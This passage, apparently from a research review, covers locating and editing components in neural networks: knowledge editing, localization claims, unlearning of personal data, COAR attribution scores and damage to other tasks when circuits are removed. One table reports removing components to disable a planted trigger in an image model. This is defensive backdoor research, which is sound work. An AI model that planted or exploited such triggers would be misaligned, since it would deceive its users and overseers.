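Tracing can still suggest where to start editing. Park and Jo's *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and trial edits both pointed to early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. But the best layers for editing only partly matched the traced ones, so they chose layers by measuring the edits directly.

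They also found that a good location doesn't guarantee a good edit. Edits worked for one-token answers but became much less reliable as answers grew longer. Park and Jo had optimized each edit for a completely masked answer, but the model passes through partly filled answers when it generates longer ones. Including these partly filled answers in the optimization restored much of the lost performance without changing the edit's location.

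### Whether a successful edit shows where a behavior resides

Researchers also reason in the opposite direction. If editing a component changes a behavior, they take this as evidence that the component was responsible for it. The toy model shows how this can go wrong. Every edit so far has set components to zero, but if an editor can choose any value, changing any one of the five components can stop the unwanted answer. Setting E to −2 brings Y to 5.0, and so does setting C to −0.4. Setting A to −4.2 also works, even though removing A has no effect. These edits succeed by making a component do something new, so they reveal little about what it did before.

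Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem in a language model with 7 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had trained probes (small classifiers) to detect truthfulness in the activations of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads. They then added a fixed vector to the output of each of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, which made the model's answers more truthful. The same technique worked much worse on random heads, so truthfulness seemed to reside in the selected ones.

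Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with edits trained to favor truthful answers. With these stronger edits, random sets of 16 heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both nearly matched training that could adjust all the heads. When they edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five were as effective as training all the heads, and none of those five had a high probe accuracy.

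The original comparison therefore confounded the edit's location with its quality. The probes and the fixed vectors came from the same activations, so the vectors may have been noisier at heads where the probes did poorly. The selected heads kept a slight advantage when the researchers scored the model's probabilities for fixed multiple-choice answers, so the selection may not have been entirely arbitrary. The experiment covers one behavior in one older model, but it shows that a successful edit needs to be compared with equally strong edits at other locations.

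### Removing information for good

Location may matter more for whether an edit lasts. This question comes up in unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model lose particular information. Nobody normally knows where a model stores a fact, so it is hard to tell whether an unlearning method changed the right weights. Two research groups solved this problem by choosing where the information would be stored.

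Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, trained new information into a random 10% of the vectors that a model's MLPs can write to the residual stream. They then tried to remove it by updating either those vectors or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods and two models, updating the originally trained vectors did not significantly improve the trade-off between forgetting the target and retaining everything else, compared with updating the others.

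In *LACUNA* (July 2026), Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues reported a more favorable result for precise edits. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters to store invented people's personal details in known weights. SimNPO, a leading removal method, removed email addresses from the smaller model almost as well as an "oracle" that could update only the correct weights. Yet SimNPO hardly targeted those weights. On a scale where 0.5 means indiscriminate changes and 1 means perfect targeting, it scored 0.515 and the oracle scored 0.915.

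The difference appeared after Boglioni and colleagues trained the edited models on other people's details and then prompted them repeatedly. The oracle's models output the fewest of the removed email addresses. Two other methods, which first try to locate the information, left much of it recoverable.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since Lee and colleagues measured the immediate trade-off, while Boglioni and colleagues also measured how much of the removed information came back. But the comparison by Boglioni and colleagues is less controlled, because the oracle differed from SimNPO in its training objective as well as its location. The two were also equally resistant to relearning numerical details. Applying the oracle's objective to the wrong weights and then retraining the model would help separate the effect of location from that of the objective.

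How the components to edit are chosen may also matter. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared edits to components that strongly affect the final answer with edits to MLPs that look up a fact earlier and add it to the model's representation of the subject. For example, these MLPs might add "basketball" to the representation of an athlete's name, and later components would turn it into an answer. Edits to the lookup MLPs held up better when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions or retrained the model on half of the removed facts. Edits to components chosen by their effect on the output often did no better than training the whole model.

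Guo and colleagues argue that output-based scores favor the later components that extract the answer. Editing those components can block one way of expressing a fact but leave the fact available to be expressed in other ways. If this is right, a component can be responsible for much of an output and still be the wrong place to remove the underlying information.

Other results vary with the type of component and the model:

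- *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports that, when removing information about people from models that process images and text, updating the top-ranked MLP layers worked better than updating random layers. Attention also had a strong tracing peak, but updating it removed very little.
- *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared narrow and spread-out edits to AI agents. Restricting the edit to the layers that tracing had identified helped in a Qwen model and hurt in a Gemma model. A proposed explanation based on the geometry of the two models then failed on another model.

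Editing a model by training can also change the mechanism that the auditor has mapped. *Navigating by Old Maps* found that circuits for skills that rely mostly on attention change drastically during parameter updates, whereas circuits for factual knowledge, which consist largely of MLPs, are much more stable. For skills that rely mostly on attention, an attribution made before the edit may be out of date by the end of training.

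### Scores built to predict edits

Attribution can guide editing well when the score measures the same operation as the edit. The clearest example is COAR, which fits a regression to the effects of random removals. Its scores predicted the effects of new removals better than one-at-a-time tests did. Shah and colleagues also used the scores to decide which components to remove permanently.

To limit side effects, they estimated each component's score on two groups of examples: targets, whose output they wanted to change, and references, whose output they wanted to preserve. They then ranked components by

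τ = (average score on targets − average score on references) / standard error of the difference

Removing components with very negative values should raise the score on the targets without much effect on the references, and removing those with very positive values should lower the target score. The researchers tried this on five kinds of problem in image models, without further training.

| Goal | Components removed | Accuracy on the target | Effect elsewhere |
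|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 | 66% to 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
| Improve the worst subgroup of bird photos | 210 | 64% to 83% | No loss in average accuracy |
| Improve the worst subgroup of celebrity photos | 26 | 47% to 85% | Test accuracy down 5% |
| Disable a planted trigger | 25 | 37% to 84% | At most 1% change on clean images |
| Resist misleading text in images | 300 | 51% to 89% | Accuracy on clean images preserved |

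Removing three of the classifier's 22,720 filters corrected one image's label from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen". The same method could correct the label of every misclassified image in the validation set, one edit at a time, with a median loss of at most 0.2% in overall accuracy.

These results are better evidence about the removed components than a successful trained edit would be, because setting a component to zero leaves much less room to add a new behavior. They don't show that the same approach works in large language models. Shah and colleagues tested COAR's predictions on two language models but edited only image models. Fitting the scores also took 50,000 to 200,000 random removals in each of the three main setups.

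COAR still adds one number per component, so it can miss overlaps like the one between C and D. C and D each have a regression score of 2.85, which predicts that removing both would lower Y to 3.5, well below the threshold, but Y actually stays at 6.2. For C and E, the prediction is 4.15 and the true value is 4.0. An auditor can use such scores to choose candidates, but should run the edited model before relying on any of them.

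### Damage to other tasks

Y alone gives no reason to choose {C, E} over {D, E}. The better choice is the pair that matters less for the model's other behaviors, and an attribution for one behavior doesn't show which pair that is.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, from May 2026, measured this kind of damage in five language models on six tasks, including addition, the Mary-and-John task and science questions. The researchers removed each task's circuit and recorded how much accuracy on that task dropped. They subtracted the average drop caused by removing each of the other five tasks' circuits instead. If the difference is close to zero, removing a task's own circuit lowers accuracy on that task no more than removing another task's circuit does.

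| Parts of the circuit | EAP-IG | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attention heads and MLPs | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

An auditor who removes whole components may therefore damage unrelated abilities about as much as the intended one. Excluding the components that two tasks share didn't solve the problem. For most tasks, removing the components found only in that task's circuit damaged the other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception. Removing its exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

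Neurons allow more selective edits, but removing the ones that recur across a task's examples can have no effect on the behavior. On the Mary-and-John task, removing them didn't change accuracy. Learned features in one Gemma model behaved much like neurons. These experiments removed large circuits, drawn from the top 10% of each model's components, so an edit to one or two heads could well be more selective.

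The attribution method also affected which components the researchers found. The two methods' scores for whole components had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. For the same task, their circuits shared 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. In the two Gemma models, MLPs made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the components in EAP-IG's circuits. It would therefore be sensible to check an EAP-IG result with a second method before editing an MLP.

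### Which measure fits which question

An auditor should therefore decide what the attribution is for before choosing a scheme.

| Audit question | What to measure | Result in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Which single edit helps most? | The effect of each candidate edit by itself, on the target and on other tasks | C or D among the five, though Y stays at 6.2; V if upstream edits are acceptable |
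| What is the smallest set that stops the answer? | Joint removals, with effects recomputed after each step | {C, E} or {D, E} |
| What share should a report state? | A complete scheme on one cut, with its score and baseline named | Shapley value: E 24%, A and B 22% each, C and D 16% each |
| What carried the signal on this run? | Removal effects with possible backups held at their recorded values | A, C, D and E if B was in reserve; if both A and B were on, nothing separates them |
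| What would take over after a repair? | Removal effects in the edited model, compared with those in the original | B, if the repair removed A |

To find the best single edit, the auditor should measure each component's effect using the values that the edit will write, since patching and ablation can give different results. If no component has a degree of responsibility of 1, removing any one component won't prevent the answer, so the auditor can skip single removals and search for sets of components.

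The auditor needs the edited model to find out what would take over. If developers will keep training the model, the auditor should also retrain a copy on related data and check whether the unwanted answer returns, as Boglioni and colleagues did with the email addresses.
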